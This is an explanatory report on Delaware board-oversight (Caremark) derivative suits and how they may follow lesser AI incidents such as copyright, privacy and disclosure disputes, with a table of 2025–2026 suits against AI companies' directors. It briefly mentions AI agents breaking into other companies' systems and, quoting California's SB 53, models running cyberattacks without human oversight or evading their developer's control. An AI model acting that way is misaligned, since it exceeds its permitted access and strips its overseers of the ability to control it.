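# Lesser AI incidents and lawsuits over board oversight

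## What is a board oversight suit, and what does it take to win one?

A board oversight suit is a lawsuit in which a shareholder accuses a company's directors, and sometimes its senior officers, of failing to oversee the company's legal compliance and most serious risks. Lawyers call the accusation a Caremark claim, after the 1996 Delaware decision that set out the duty. To win, the shareholder has to show bad faith, not just bad management. In practice, this means showing that the directors made no real attempt to learn about a central risk, or saw clear warnings and knowingly ignored them.

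According to *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025), every major corporate fiasco now leads to a board oversight suit, from Boeing's 737 MAX crashes to Facebook's violations of user privacy. AI companies have mostly had lesser incidents, such as fines, settlements over deaths linked to chatbots, data breaches, failed products, and AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. But the largest fear about AI is a single incident that kills or ruins people on a mass scale. If boards get sued over lesser incidents, which risks will they watch?

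Much of the answer comes from Delaware law. The state where a company is incorporated sets the rules for its directors, and roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, writes Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank.

### Whose claim it is

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act honestly for the company's benefit. When a breach of either duty costs the company money, the claim for that money belongs to the company, and the directors themselves would normally decide whether to bring it.

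In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company, not to the shareholder or anyone hurt in the underlying incident. A death therefore matters to the case mainly for what it cost the company. Chief Justice Strine (2019) acknowledged this in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about contaminated ice cream. He wrote that three people had died and that, "less consequentially, but nonetheless important for this litigation", shareholders had also suffered losses.

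Courts limit derivative suits because each one takes the decision whether to sue away from the board. A shareholder must first ask the directors to sue or explain, with specific facts about individual directors, why asking would be pointless. This second option is called demand futility. Since 2021, Delaware courts have assessed each director separately. A director does not count as impartial if they gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or are too close to someone in either position. If at least half the board is not impartial, the shareholder may go ahead without asking.

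The directors are usually the defendants in an oversight suit, so whether it would be futile to ask the board to sue tends to depend on their own likely liability. The main question, whether the alleged facts would amount to bad faith, therefore comes at the start of the case, and a judge has to decide it from the written filings before any witness testifies.

### Caremark, Stone and the meaning of bad faith

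For decades Delaware directors could largely assume their employees were honest. The state's Supreme Court held in 1963 that, without cause for suspicion, a board need not run "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing. Chancellor Allen (1996) narrowed that rule in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*. Caremark was a health care company whose payments to doctors had led to federal indictments, a guilty plea to mail fraud and payments of about $250 million. Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that will bring them timely information about legal compliance and business performance. He left the system's level of detail to the board's judgment.

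Allen also made the duty very hard to enforce. A plaintiff had to show "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight". He called this test "quite high" and argued that a less demanding one would drive good people off boards. The case against the Caremark directors fell well short of the test. They had an internal audit plan, an ethics committee and lawyers' advice that the contracts were lawful, and Allen called the claims against them "extremely weak". He was ruling only on whether to approve a settlement, under which the directors paid nothing and the company promised a new compliance committee and twice-yearly reports to the board.

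Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the test. Justice Holland (2006), in *Stone v. Ritter*, set out the two kinds of claim that courts still use:

- In a reporting-system claim, the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- In a red-flags claim, they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so ignored the warnings it gave or should have given them.

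Either way, the shareholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job; gross negligence is not enough. Holland took his account of bad faith from an earlier case about the Walt Disney Company, which gave three examples: acting for some purpose other than the company's interest, intending to break the law, and deliberately failing to act despite a known duty, which is the basis for oversight claims.

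*Stone* also moved oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty. The *Caremark* complaint had alleged a breach of the duty of care, and Delaware lets company charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness. The Caremark directors had such a clause and planned to rely on it, but no charter clause can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. Because the court in *Stone* treated a conscious failure of oversight as disloyalty, plaintiffs could still seek damages from directors with charter protection, but they had to prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty.

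The directors won in *Stone* because a serious compliance failure did not by itself meet that test. Employees of AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had failed to report suspicious transactions connected with a Ponzi scheme. The bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and the Treasury's financial crimes unit found that its anti-money-laundering programme lacked adequate board oversight. But a consultant's report, which regulators had required and the plaintiffs had cited, described a compliance department of nineteen people, annual presentations to the board and quarterly reviews by a board committee. The plaintiffs also conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. In Holland's view, the plaintiffs were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

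### The Blue Bell case

*Marchand v. Barnhill* is the model of an oversight claim that survived a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made only ice cream. Between 2009 and 2013, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found problems at its plants, including condensation dripping into cartons and, on one visit, a spider and its web near the ingredients. The company had five positive tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill, in 2013 and ten in 2014.

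Blue Bell's managers knew about the positive listeria tests but, going by the minutes, the board did not. It met in late January 2014, days after an outside laboratory had twice reported positive samples from the Oklahoma plant, and the minutes contain no mention of the tests or of listeria. The only reference to food safety that year came in September, when an executive told the directors that a sanitation audit had gone well. In February 2015 Texas health officials notified the company of positive samples. The board met six days later and did not discuss them. A limited recall began that month, and when the directors learned of it they left the response to management. In March they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive. By late April Blue Bell had recalled everything it sold. Eight people had fallen ill, three of whom had died. The company shut its plants, laid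 off more than a third of its workers and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders.

The Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company disputes, dismissed the suit, with some justification. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and the monitoring that food regulations required, and its executives regularly briefed the board on operations. The judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that the controls had worked badly, which is not a basis for an oversight claim.

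The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Controls lower down the company did not show that the board itself had any means of watching food safety. Strine noted that no board committee was responsible for the subject, the full board set aside no regular time for it, and no rule or expectation required managers to pass safety reports up to the board. From this, and from minutes that did not mention the subject while test results got worse, the court inferred that the directors had consciously failed to attempt a reporting system. The court set a low bar. Directors must make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try", which the law firm Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) picks out as the central phrase.

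The case against the directors therefore rested mainly on their ignorance. A red-flags claim would have been hard to win, because the warnings had reached managers but not the board.

The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it took the shareholder's well-pleaded facts as true and drew every reasonable inference in the shareholder's favour. Nobody had testified, and no court ever found a Blue Bell director liable.

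### Which risks and which warnings count

Courts call a risk mission-critical when it is so central to the business that they expect the board itself to monitor it. The court used that phrase for food safety at Blue Bell (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Bad Faith Monitoring on Food Safety Issues*, 2019). It reasoned that a company with one product survives only if customers trust it. There is no fixed list of such risks. Meson's examples are money-laundering controls at a bank and content-moderation algorithms at a social media platform.

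The label matters because directors almost never leave direct evidence of bad faith. Shapira quotes a Delaware judge's remark that sophisticated, well-advised people "do not formally document bad faith decisions". Judges rely instead on indirect evidence, including the importance of the risk. It is ordinary for a board to delegate a minor matter and forget it, but it is harder to believe that a board acted in good faith if it never asked about the one thing that could destroy the company.

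A red flag is a warning clear enough that ignoring it suggests bad faith. Directors receive reports of possible problems all the time and need not act on each one. Shapira finds that courts look at how clear the warning was and how directly it pointed to the "corporate trauma", their term for the serious harm to the company that the shareholder blames on the board. A vague or loosely related warning is only a yellow flag.

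The kind of rule at stake also matters. Positive law means binding statutes and regulations. Business risk is the chance that a lawful decision turns out badly, and courts leave it to the board. The leading example is the 2009 *Citigroup* decision, in which shareholders accused the bank's directors of missing the dangers of its subprime mortgage holdings. Cydney Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley, contrasts it with a typical Caremark case, which concerns employee misconduct or violations of law. The Citigroup oversight claim failed. If it had succeeded, shareholders could have accused directors of disloyalty after any large trading loss.

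The line between compliance and business risk is less firm than it sounds. Both Allen and Strine described the duty to monitor as covering the company's performance as well as its compliance, and Shapira lists whether the duty extends to business risk as an open question. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, argues that a risk outside positive law might still qualify if the company depends on it heavily enough and non-binding standards point to a duty to act. It relies on a case in which the claim failed and the judge said he could imagine liability only in "an extreme hypothetical". For now, a shareholder who can't point to a broken law is in a weak position. The Blue Bell shareholder could point to federal and state food rules, which Strine described at some length before he reached the facts.

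### From incident to settlement

An oversight suit can recover only what the company lost, so it starts with an incident that caused a loss, such as a fine, a recall, a settlement with victims, or a fall in the value of the business.

The shareholder's lawyers then ask for the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute. They must show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. Since amendments in 2025, they can ordinarily expect little more than a defined set of formal documents, chiefly board minutes and materials given to directors. These are the documents that matter for an oversight claim. For example, omissions from Blue Bell's minutes hurt its directors, while AmSouth's records helped clear its directors.

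The shareholder then files a complaint, and the defendants move to dismiss it. The Blue Bell shareholder filed in August 2017, more than two years after the recall, and the Court of Chancery dismissed his suit in September 2018. He was also suing two executives, and for that claim he needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight of the board's fifteen votes. The court found that he had done so for only seven. On appeal, the Supreme Court also doubted the impartiality of W.J. Rankin, which brought the count to eight. Rankin was a retired finance chief who had spent 28 years at the company and owed his career to the family that ran it. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

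Most oversight claims end at the motion to dismiss. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and Shapira writes that for years courts routinely threw such claims out. He sees a marked change since then, with judges more willing to grant access to records and to fault directors for what they failed to find out. Even so, few claims survived dismissal in the four years after *Marchand*. Those that did include suits over a cancer drug trial at Clovis Oncology, syringes at the distributor AmerisourceBergen, the Boeing crashes, opioid sales at Walmart and, against one officer only, sexual harassment at McDonald's.

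A claim that survives a motion to dismiss becomes worth settling, because the next stages are the exchange of evidence and a trial. Blue Bell's case settled for $60 million in July 2020, before trial, according to Irvin, Tucker and colleagues in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*. Directors seldom expect to pay such sums themselves. They rely first on the company's promise to cover them and then on liability insurance.

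In mid-May 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk. Any account of how the existing test will apply to AI is therefore a forecast. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the bad-faith standard will stay the same and only the proof will change. He says directors need not understand how a model works, but they should be able to show that they asked about its failures and arranged to be told of them.

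### Where a lesser incident ends

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, offers a usable border between lesser and catastrophic. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

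- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Because of the words "single incident", deaths from separate incidents are not counted together. If a chatbot harmed sixty people in sixty unrelated conversations, the harm would not meet the threshold.

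Blue Bell is low on this scale. Eight people fell ill, three of them died, and the settlement was six percent of the billion-dollar figure. The two older cases involved no deaths, and the companies paid about $250 million and $50 million. Fines and settlements are not property damage, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves little doubt that the law of board oversight developed around events that SB 53 would not count as catastrophes. Boeing is the exception among the well-known cases, since each of its two crashes killed more than 150 people. The company survived both, so shareholders could still sue on its behalf.

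## Why would such suits follow lesser incidents and not a catastrophe?

As the Boeing case shows, nothing in the law confines oversight suits to smaller events. The reasons to expect most of them to follow lesser incidents are practical:

1. Lesser incidents happen far more often.
2. They leave the company with a cost that someone can count.
3. They leave a solvent company to sue for and working courts to sue in.
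4. They produce records that a complaint can quote, such as regulators' findings and evidence from earlier suits.
5. The lawyers who bring these suits live on a share of what they recover, so they choose cases by expected return.

This argument depends mainly on frequency and lawyers' pay, because the other three premises are true of many catastrophes as well as lesser incidents.

### How often shareholders sue over AI

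Shareholder lawsuits give a rough idea of how often AI gets companies into trouble with their investors. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), produced with Stanford Law School, lists 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026. The yearly total stayed between five and eight from 2020 to 2023, then rose to 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Of the 15 cases in the first half of 2026, seven concern the development of AI and six concern data centres or hardware. Cornerstone classified no filings as cybersecurity cases in that half-year, for the first time since 2016.

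Securities class actions are different from oversight suits. In a securities class action, people who bought a company's stock claim it misled them, and any money goes to them, not to the company. The same trouble can lead to both a class action and a derivative suit. Investors in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, filed a class action on January 12, 2026, and a derivative suit followed on March 5, according to Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink the AI Governance Gap* (2026).

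Cornerstone's AI count leaves out derivative suits, but the firm's other data allow a guess at their number. Bulan, Davis and Hingorani (2026), in *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes*, found that 301 of 624 securities class actions settled between 2019 and mid-2026 (48 percent) had a parallel derivative suit. If the 46 AI-related class actions filed since the start of 2024 follow that pattern, they have drawn about 22 derivative suits. The real number could be much higher or lower, because the pattern comes only from class actions that settled, and some of the 46 will be dismissed. The estimate also misses derivative suits that follow other kinds of cases, such as those against the leaders of Adobe, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple that followed copyright claims over AI training (The D&O Diary, *What to Watch in the World of D&O*, 2026).

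This evidence doesn't measure incidents directly, and many of the class actions concern disappointing results that hurt only investors. But the first premise depends only on how common lesser incidents are relative to catastrophes. Investors already file more than a dozen AI lawsuits a year, while even one event that met SB 53's definition of a catastrophe would be extraordinary.

### What a catastrophe would leave behind

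Fines and settlements are specific dollar amounts, such as the $250 million Allen cited in the Caremark case. They can be much larger even when no one is killed or injured. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had trained its models on improperly obtained copies of their books.

A catastrophe would cost the company more, but the total might take years to settle, which would delay a suit more than prevent it. According to Shapira, the court in the Walmart opioid case faced this problem and could try the directors' liability first, then decide the size of the loss once the other cases against the company had ended.

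Solvency matters more, but the claim survives even bankruptcy. It normally passes to the bankrupt company's estate, and a trustee can pursue it for creditors. The D&O Diary cites Tricolor Holdings, whose bankruptcy led to criminal and civil cases and to allegations of poor oversight. Directors' insurance can still pay after a bankruptcy. Shareholders lose control of the suit and, usually, any benefit from it.

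Shareholders can also lose the right to sue when the company survives. After a mine explosion, Massey Energy agreed to merge with another company. The merger would have ended its shareholders' right to pursue their claims against the directors, so they went to court to stop it, arguing that the price left out the value of those claims.

Courts would still be working after an event that killed 51 people, which is enough to meet SB 53's threshold. The argument that suits need working courts therefore applies only to far larger disasters, after which a lawsuit would be irrelevant. Shareholders could sue over the wide range of catastrophes between those two scales.

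The premise about records is true, but it does little to distinguish lesser incidents from a catastrophe. According to Shapira, almost all oversight claims come after a regulator's announcement or enforcement action, or after private suits under other laws. By then, someone else has done much of the investigating. For example, a complaint against Alphabet's board relies on a "tidal wave of litigation" over AI training, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Such public material has probably become more valuable since Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to internal records in 2025.

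Some evidence links official action to better results for plaintiffs. Bulan and colleagues compared derivative settlements that brought the company money with those that brought only reforms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had taken action over the same events in 25.6 percent of the first group and 13.6 percent of the second. For criminal charges, the figures were 7.7 and 3.2 percent. But only 39 settlements brought in money, of which ten involved SEC action and three involved criminal charges. The misconduct may also have been worse in those 39 cases, since the class actions that ran alongside them settled for a median of $38.2 million, compared with $12.2 million for the others.

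Investigations of lesser incidents add to the public record every year. A catastrophe would also lead to investigations, probably more of them, but only after it happened.

### How the lawyers get paid

The shareholder named in a derivative suit often has little money at stake. The lawyers usually pay for the case and collect a fee only if it produces something. According to *Attorneys' Fee Awards in Delaware* (Prestipino and Klausner, 2025), the state's judges tend to award lawyers 10 to 15 percent of the recovery if a case settles early, 15 to 25 percent after several depositions and some motions, and up to 33 percent after a trial. They can award a lower percentage when the recovery is very large. In one case with an award of more than $2 billion, the lawyers got 15 percent, or about $300 million.

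Prestipino and Klausner write that fees would ideally lead lawyers to bring every case worth more than it costs and no others. Fees from successful cases therefore have to cover the costs of unsuccessful ones. The paper defends Delaware against critics who think its lawyers earn too much, and Klausner represents plaintiffs in some Delaware cases. But the critics object mainly to the size of the fees relative to the hours worked, so on either view a lawyer has good reason to look for a large recovery with a decent chance of success.

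Walker Newell, writing for the insurance broker Gallagher in August 2026, reached much the same conclusion from the other side of these cases. He says "there has to be good money in it" for plaintiffs' lawyers to bring a derivative suit, and that the best targets are companies with high valuations. Lawyers struggle to get interested in a bad event that does the business no direct harm, he says, though he allows for "some creative cases". He cites a Bloomberg analysis in which AI-related companies made up more than half the value of the S&P 500, and expects lawyers to keep looking for cases among such companies.

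Newell's employer earns money from the insurance he recommends, which gives him a reason to exaggerate the danger. Still, he plays down the AI suits filed so far, calling the copyright ones "a bit like placeholders", and says derivative cases are hard to win.

A Delaware company can generally pay its directors' legal bills, but it cannot pay their settlement in a derivative suit, because that would mean paying the company with its own money. The settlement usually has to come from Side A insurance, which covers directors when the company can't or won't. An oversight suit can also be insured when the original dispute isn't. The D&O Diary notes that directors' policies don't normally cover copyright infringement, but typically cover a claim that directors breached their duties by allowing it. Some insurers have considered excluding AI claims, though the D&O Diary doubts that such exclusions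 will spread while insurers are competing hard for business.

Insurance policy limits cap the recovery, however much harm the incident did. The cap may be low at some AI companies. Newell says certain fast-growing private firms carry little of this insurance for their size.

Most derivative settlements are modest. Of the 164 that Bulan and colleagues studied, 24 percent brought the company any money, and the median among those that paid was $9.2 million. The rest brought only reforms, such as extra independent directors or new reporting to board committees. Blue Bell's $60 million settlement was far above the usual range. The sample leaves out every suit that a judge dismissed, so the average return on filing one is lower than these figures suggest.

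### A worked example

The example below covers one AI company over one year. All its numbers are invented, though the 20 percent fee falls in the middle of Delaware's scale.

| | Mid-sized incident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 0.1% |
| Chance that shareholders can still sue afterwards | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that the suit brings in money | 10% | 40% |
| Settlement | $30 million | $250 million |
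| Lawyer's fee at 20% | $6 million | $50 million |
| Expected fee | $120,000 | $10,000 |

The expected fee is the fee multiplied by the three chances. Compared with the lesser incident, the catastrophe is four times as likely to produce a settlement once shareholders can sue, and the fee is more than eight times as large, but the lawyer's expected fee is a twelfth as much. The two expected fees would be equal if the annual chance of a catastrophe rose from 0.1 to 1.2 percent.

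With these numbers, the expected fee is lower for the catastrophe only because insurers and directors could not pay more than $250 million. Suppose the catastrophe cost the company a hundred times as much as the mid-sized incident, and the settlement could grow in proportion. The settlement would then be $3 billion, the fee would be $600 million and the expected fee would be $120,000, the same as for the smaller event.

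But lawyers decide whether to sue after an incident has happened, so they don't choose in advance between a catastrophe and a lesser incident. Once a catastrophe has happened and the company has survived it, the expected fee is 40 percent of $50 million, or $20 million, compared with $600,000 for a mid-sized incident that has already happened. Any lawyer would take the catastrophe case. The economics help explain why most suits will come from lesser incidents, and why law firms will get most of their practice on those, but they don't suggest that anyone would pass up a suit over a catastrophe.

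### Does somebody have to die?

The best-known successful claims followed deaths, including those over Blue Bell's ice cream, Boeing's crashes and Walmart's opioid sales. If courts allow oversight suits to proceed only when people have died, most lesser incidents would never support a claim, so their number hardly matters.

This objection is partly right, because deaths make it easier to argue that the risk was central to the business and may also affect how a judge reads the board's records. Shapira, who broadly welcomes the revival of these suits, concedes that judges find it hard not to second-guess directors when they already know about an opioid crisis or a plane crash.

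But a suit can survive a motion to dismiss even if nobody died. Shapira's list of claims that did survive includes *Hughes v. Hu*, which concerned financial reporting, and the suit over Facebook's handling of user privacy. In both, the shareholders could point to legal rules that the company had allegedly broken.

By contrast, a judge dismissed an oversight claim in a 2023 case about Segway, the scooter maker. The company, under new owners, had accused its former president of ignoring reports that customers owed it more and more money. The judge reasoned that executives see signs of worsening business every day and that an oversight claim is not meant to make them guarantee good results.

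Such suits are therefore most realistic after incidents that fall between nuisance and catastrophe. At a minimum, the company has broken a law, or is credibly accused of breaking one, and has incurred costs beyond legal fees, such as a fine, a settlement or a recall. Newell doubts that defense costs alone are enough. By that standard, most AI copyright suits still fall short, because the huge liabilities they could bring had not arisen when he wrote, except at Anthropic.

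Shareholders file such suits anyway, and lawyers' fees may explain why. Bulan and colleagues found that when a derivative settlement brought the company no money, the lawyers still received a median of $0.8 million.

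## Which AI incidents have already led shareholders to sue boards?

Most of the AI-related suits against boards so far arose from copyright disputes. Between December 2025 and November 2026, shareholders filed at least nine derivative suits over AI or closely related conduct against the leaders of seven technology companies. Six concern the books, videos and other material companies used to train their models. Two concern what companies told investors about AI and their business, and one concerns privacy.

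| Filed | Company | Court | Subject | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2025 | DoubleVerify | Southern District of New York | Statements to investors | Complaint |
| March 5, 2026 | CoreWeave | District of New Jersey | Statements to investors | Complaint |
| April 24, 2026 | Adobe | Northern District of California | Training data | Request to combine with the second suit, August 2026 |
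| June 2026 | Adobe (second suit) | Northern District of California | Training data | Request to combine with the first suit, August 2026 |
| June 30, 2026 | Microsoft | Western District of Washington | Training data | Notice of a related class action, July 2026 |
| July or August 2026 | Nvidia | Not reported | Training data | Complaint |
| August 14, 2026 | Apple | Northern District of California | Training data and voice recordings | Complaint |
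| September 2026 | Alphabet | Northern District of California | Privacy | Complaint |
| November 11, 2026 | Alphabet (second suit) | Northern District of California | Training data and voice recordings | No response from Alphabet by November 29 |

There are probably more suits than the table lists, because a derivative suit that repeats an existing class action attracts little notice. Every court named in the table is federal. Oversight claims arise under state law, but at least five of these shareholders also claim that directors broke federal rules on proxy statements, the documents a company sends its shareholders before they vote. The federal claim lets them sue in federal court, where the judge applies the corporate law of the state of incorporation to the rest of the case. The accounts below describe allegations, not findings.

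### Statements to investors

DoubleVerify checks whether real people see online ads, and charges a premium for a service that uses AI to place ads. In her *Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2025), Susana Kaszirer alleges that generative AI made bots harder to tell from people, which made the service less useful. Advertisers moved to closed platforms such as Meta's and Amazon's, where DoubleVerify could do less. Its stock fell 21, 39 and 36 percent after three disappointing announcements in 2024 and 2025. In March 2025, the research firm Adalytics reported that DoubleVerify's customers were regularly paying for ads shown to bots.

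Kaszirer accuses the directors of approving misleading statements while some of them sold their own shares. She also alleges that the board "utterly failed to implement controls", which closely follows the wording of the reporting-system claim in *Stone*. She wants damages, punitive damages and stronger board supervision, and she wants two executives to contribute to whatever DoubleVerify has to pay in a related securities class action.

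Most of the alleged harm came from other people's AI. The D&O Diary's *Digital Ad Analytic Firm Hit with AI-Related Disclosure Suit* (2025) makes this point and predicts more suits over risks from competitors, customers and criminals. But losing customers to a change in the market is usually a business risk, while the alleged overbilling is closer to the kind of misconduct that oversight claims require.

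The CoreWeave suit has a similar origin. According to Law360, the plaintiffs in the earlier class action question whether investors were fully informed about the company's capacity limits and its dependence on a few customers. The derivative plaintiff alleges that the company's leaders lacked the internal controls to ensure that public statements about its growth were accurate. A later section discusses whether disappointing results can support an oversight claim at all.

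### Training data

A pension fund that owned Adobe shares filed the first training-data suit. According to The D&O Diary, the fund alleges that Adobe trained SlimLM, a set of small language models for phones, on data that included Books3, a collection of pirated books. The fund says Adobe's shares fell by more than 25 percent after copyright holders sued. It also blames the company's AI strategy for the chief executive's departure in March 2026. It wants damages and governance reforms.

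The fund mainly accuses directors of knowing about the infringement and says they "adopted and implemented an unlawful plan". Unlike an ordinary oversight claim, this accusation fits another of Holland's examples of bad faith, the intent to break the law. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly have the company break the law are disloyal even if the company profits. The fund must therefore show that directors knew the conduct was illegal, but it doesn't need to show that the board's monitoring was poor.

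Bad faith is hard to show while the law remains unsettled. ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* cites law professor Ann Lipton on the uncertainty over whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works. A director who relied on a lawyer's advice that such training is legal has a good defense against a claim of bad faith, even if a court later disagrees with the lawyer.

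The second Adobe suit focuses more on the company's statements. The plaintiff alleges that Adobe claimed to train on licensed content while relying on an unlicensed dataset called SlimPajama, according to *Adobe directors, officers sued again by shareholders* (2026), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The plaintiffs in both suits then asked the court to combine them, according to the blog's *Plaintiffs in SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust & Hirschberger seek to consolidate* (2026).

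Microsoft's case extends the theory to a business partner's conduct. Authors and publishers had been suing Microsoft since September 2023. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers* (2026) explains that the shareholder, Eric Anderson, objects to Microsoft investing in OpenAI and supplying the computing power OpenAI used for training. He also alleges that the board used misleading proxy statements to defeat shareholder proposals about copyright risk, and that the company hid problems with Copilot, its AI assistant.

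Anderson alleges that the directors "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI, according to The D&O Diary. That helps him argue that they knew what was happening, but it makes it almost impossible to claim that the board had no reporting system. He claims "substantial damages" to Microsoft. Soon after filing, he notified the court of a related class action over Microsoft's AI products, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright shareholder derivative suit plaintiff Anderson files notice to relate case* (2026).

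The Nvidia plaintiffs make the familiar claim that the company's leaders failed to remove copyrighted works from its datasets. The passage Newell quotes describes a future loss, in which Nvidia "will be subject to potentially massive liability". By mid-August, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Before retiring, Tim Cook sued in copyright shareholder derivative lawsuit* (2026) had counted five such copyright suits, including the new one against Apple's leaders.

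Phil Rosen, an Apple shareholder, alleges in his *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that Apple trained its OpenELM language models on Books3, which held about 196,640 pirated books, and a video model on clips from about 3.1 million YouTube videos. He also alleges that Apple took voiceprints from recordings without the speakers' consent. Copyright holders had filed two class actions against Apple, in September 2025 and April 2026.

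Rosen's most useful evidence may be what Apple's board told shareholders. A union-linked fund asked in 2024 for a report on Apple's use of AI and objected to training on copyrighted works without consent. A 2025 proposal called for a report on the risks of using data improperly. The board opposed both requests, so it can hardly argue that nobody had raised the subject. In 2025 it replied that the lawsuits cited in the proposal concerned other companies, and that Apple did a "legal review for each component in the training corpus". If the review was real, it's evidence of monitoring, but it also raises the question of what the reviewers found and whether they told the board.

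Rosen wants damages, governance reforms and the return of any benefits the defendants gained wrongfully. Nobody yet knows what the copyright cases will cost, so he also claims other losses. He says Apple wasted about $45 billion buying its own shares at inflated prices. He also says it should have removed its chief executive, Tim Cook, which would have saved about $212 million in pay.

The training-data suits are not fully independent of one another. The Adobe *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) lists David Wissbroecker as the pension fund's lawyer, and he is also listed, at a different firm, as one of Rosen's lawyers in the Apple case. Both complaints use the phrase "ask forgiveness not approval", and a footnote in the Apple complaint cites Apple's proxy statement with a web address that contains Adobe's stock symbol. Rosen and his lawyers then used much of the same argument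 against Alphabet.

### Alphabet's privacy record

Before Rosen's suit, an Oklahoma police pension fund sued Alphabet's leaders over privacy. Little of that case concerns AI, but unlike most of the training-data suits, it involves large losses that the company has already paid and a long series of warnings about the company's own conduct.

Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) lists more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general over location tracking and Google's "Incognito" browsing mode. It also lists over €600 million in French penalties and a $350 million settlement over privacy problems that the company had concealed from shareholders. The fund makes a conventional red-flags claim. It calls privacy mission-critical, says the directors provided only the appearance of oversight, and wants the directors and officers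 held personally accountable.

### How a copyright claim becomes a claim against directors

In *Rosen v. Pichai*, Rosen relies on suits that other people had brought against Google. Authors, artists and musicians say Google copied their work, and voice professionals say it used their voices. Rosen, who is suing on Alphabet's behalf, argues that these claims expose Alphabet to large costs, and that its leaders knowingly caused this and should repay the company.

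The alleged copying involves several datasets, including the pirate book site Z-Library and the image collection LAION-400M, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026). The voice claim relies on an Illinois law on biometric data. Rosen says Google took voiceprints from hundreds of thousands of hours of speech without giving the speakers written notice or getting their written consent. This claim may be easier to tie to positive law because the statute specifies the steps a company must take. Alphabet could still argue that training a voice model doesn't involve taking voiceprints.

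Rosen argues that the directors knew of the danger. He cites the outsiders' suits, which began in July 2023, and a $100 million settlement of an earlier biometric case against Google. In Law360's summary, he accuses the directors of ignoring red flags, but he also accuses them of adopting an unlawful strategy. These are different claims, because the directors could have ignored warnings about a strategy they never approved.

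To show demand futility, Rosen would need to cast doubt on the impartiality of five of the ten directors he names. He notes that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, each hold about a quarter of the votes, which could help him argue that other directors depend on them. But Delaware courts usually require more than voting power, such as the personal ties that raised doubt about Rankin's impartiality in the Blue Bell case.

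Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training*, reports that Rosen is seeking unspecified damages for Alphabet, the return of executive pay, and changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law.

The largest figure in the case comes from share buybacks. Between April 2023 and November 2025, Alphabet spent $169.6 billion on 1.147 billion of its own shares, or about $148 a share. Rosen argues that investors didn't know about the legal risk in its AI models, so the shares were overpriced and Alphabet paid too much. If hiding the risk accounted for 1 percent of the price, the overpayment would be about $1.7 billion. This lets him claim a loss that has already happened, even though the copyright cases are unresolved.

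But the theory conflicts with his evidence of red flags. The public lawsuits that he says warned the directors would also have warned investors, and the first came only three months after the buyback period began. Rosen could reply that investors knew about the suits but not what was in the datasets, and that Alphabet reassured them by describing its work as "responsible AI". He would then need evidence that the directors knew more than the public did. The Apple case has the same weakness. The buybacks he complains of came after Apple released OpenELM in April 2024 with documentation that, by Rosen's account, pointed to Books3.

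### Anthropic's settlement and the placeholder objection

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the main basis for calling these copyright risks massive. Anthropic disclosed it the day authors sued Apple, according to Publishers Weekly's *Apple Sued by Authors for Copyright Infringement* (2025), and a judge approved it in July 2026. Rosen cites the payment against both Apple and Alphabet, but he wrongly attributes it to the suit brought by Concord and other music publishers. The payment settled the authors' class action, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

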